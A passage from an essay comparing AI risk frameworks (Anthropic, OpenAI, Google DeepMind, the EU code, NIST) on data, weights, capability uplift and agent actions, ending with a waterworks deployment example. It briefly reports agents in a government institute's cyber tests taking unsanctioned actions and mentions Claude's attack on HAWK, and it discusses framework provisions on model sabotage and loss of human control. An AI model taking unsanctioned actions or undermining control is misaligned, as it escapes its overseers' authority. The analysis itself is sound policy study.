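Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. This was largely true of its research on dangerous capabilities and on keeping AI systems under control. Later in 2025, the institute launched a fund for alignment research, and in 2026 it reported that agents in its own cyber tests had taken unsanctioned actions. No attacker had directed those agents, so on Khlaaf's definition the institute was still doing safety work. The clearest loss was in work on bias. A medical model that misses cancers in dark-skinned patients can kill people, but an institute that sets bias aside has little reason to study such failures.

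### What current frameworks protect

Companies and public bodies have to make the same choice when they write frameworks for managing AI risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* serve a similar purpose to Anthropic's policy. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and the code's "Safety and Security" chapter covers the most capable models. NIST publishes voluntary advice for organisations of all kinds, including a general framework for AI risk (2023), a supplement on generative AI (2024) and draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity (2025). The table gives dates because these documents change often; Anthropic issued five new versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

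| Document | Users' data | Model weights | Capability uplift | Agent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Yes | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No tracked category | Yes | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | Partly, with several kinds of autonomy still under study |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No threshold | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Partly, for models that might undermine human control |
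| EU code, July 2025 | Not among its four named risks | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | Yes, as loss of control |
| NIST, 2023 to 2025 | Yes | Yes | Weapons, cyberattacks | In general terms |

The three companies start from severe harm and treat the theft of weights as one possible cause, much as Khlaaf recommends. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that neither using a product nor stealing the weights would make people significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could automate AI research, it adds that developers under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. This exception suggests that Anthropic does not guard its weights mainly as valuable property.

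Anthropic's August report has a similar structure. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims, and the seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The report lists weight security among the measures that could block harmful actions by the company's own models.

NIST is closer to Qi and colleagues' position. Its general framework lists safety, security and privacy as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. Qi and colleagues point out that it refers readers to fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, and to NIST's own cybersecurity framework for security. The general framework covers more kinds of risk than the companies do, but it leaves each organisation to decide which matter most.

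The companies leave the protection of users' data to their privacy policies and data protection law, which is reasonable if confidentiality is a separate duty. Their choices about uplift are harder to explain. Anthropic's policy sets no separate threshold for help with cyberattacks, even though the company published Claude's attack on HAWK 20 days after the July version took effect. The policy focuses on catastrophes, and Anthropic handles other misuse through its usage rules, but a serious weakness in widely used cryptography could cause enormous damage.

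The high thresholds also exclude many ordinary disasters. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's threshold for harmful agents concerns sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe. If the waterworks assistant misread a unit and poisoned 50 people, the harm would reach neither threshold. The EU code comes closer to covering this case, because it requires developers to report a death within ten days and the theft of weights within five, but reporting a death afterwards does not show the waterworks how to prevent it.

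Someone therefore has to assess the assistant where it works. The vendor can supply test results and a list of known failures, but only the waterworks knows how long treated water stays in its tank, which alarms its operators ignore, and how the river changes in a storm. The AI Act divides some of its duties between vendors and the organisations that use their systems, and it classes AI systems that serve as safety components in a water supply as high-risk.
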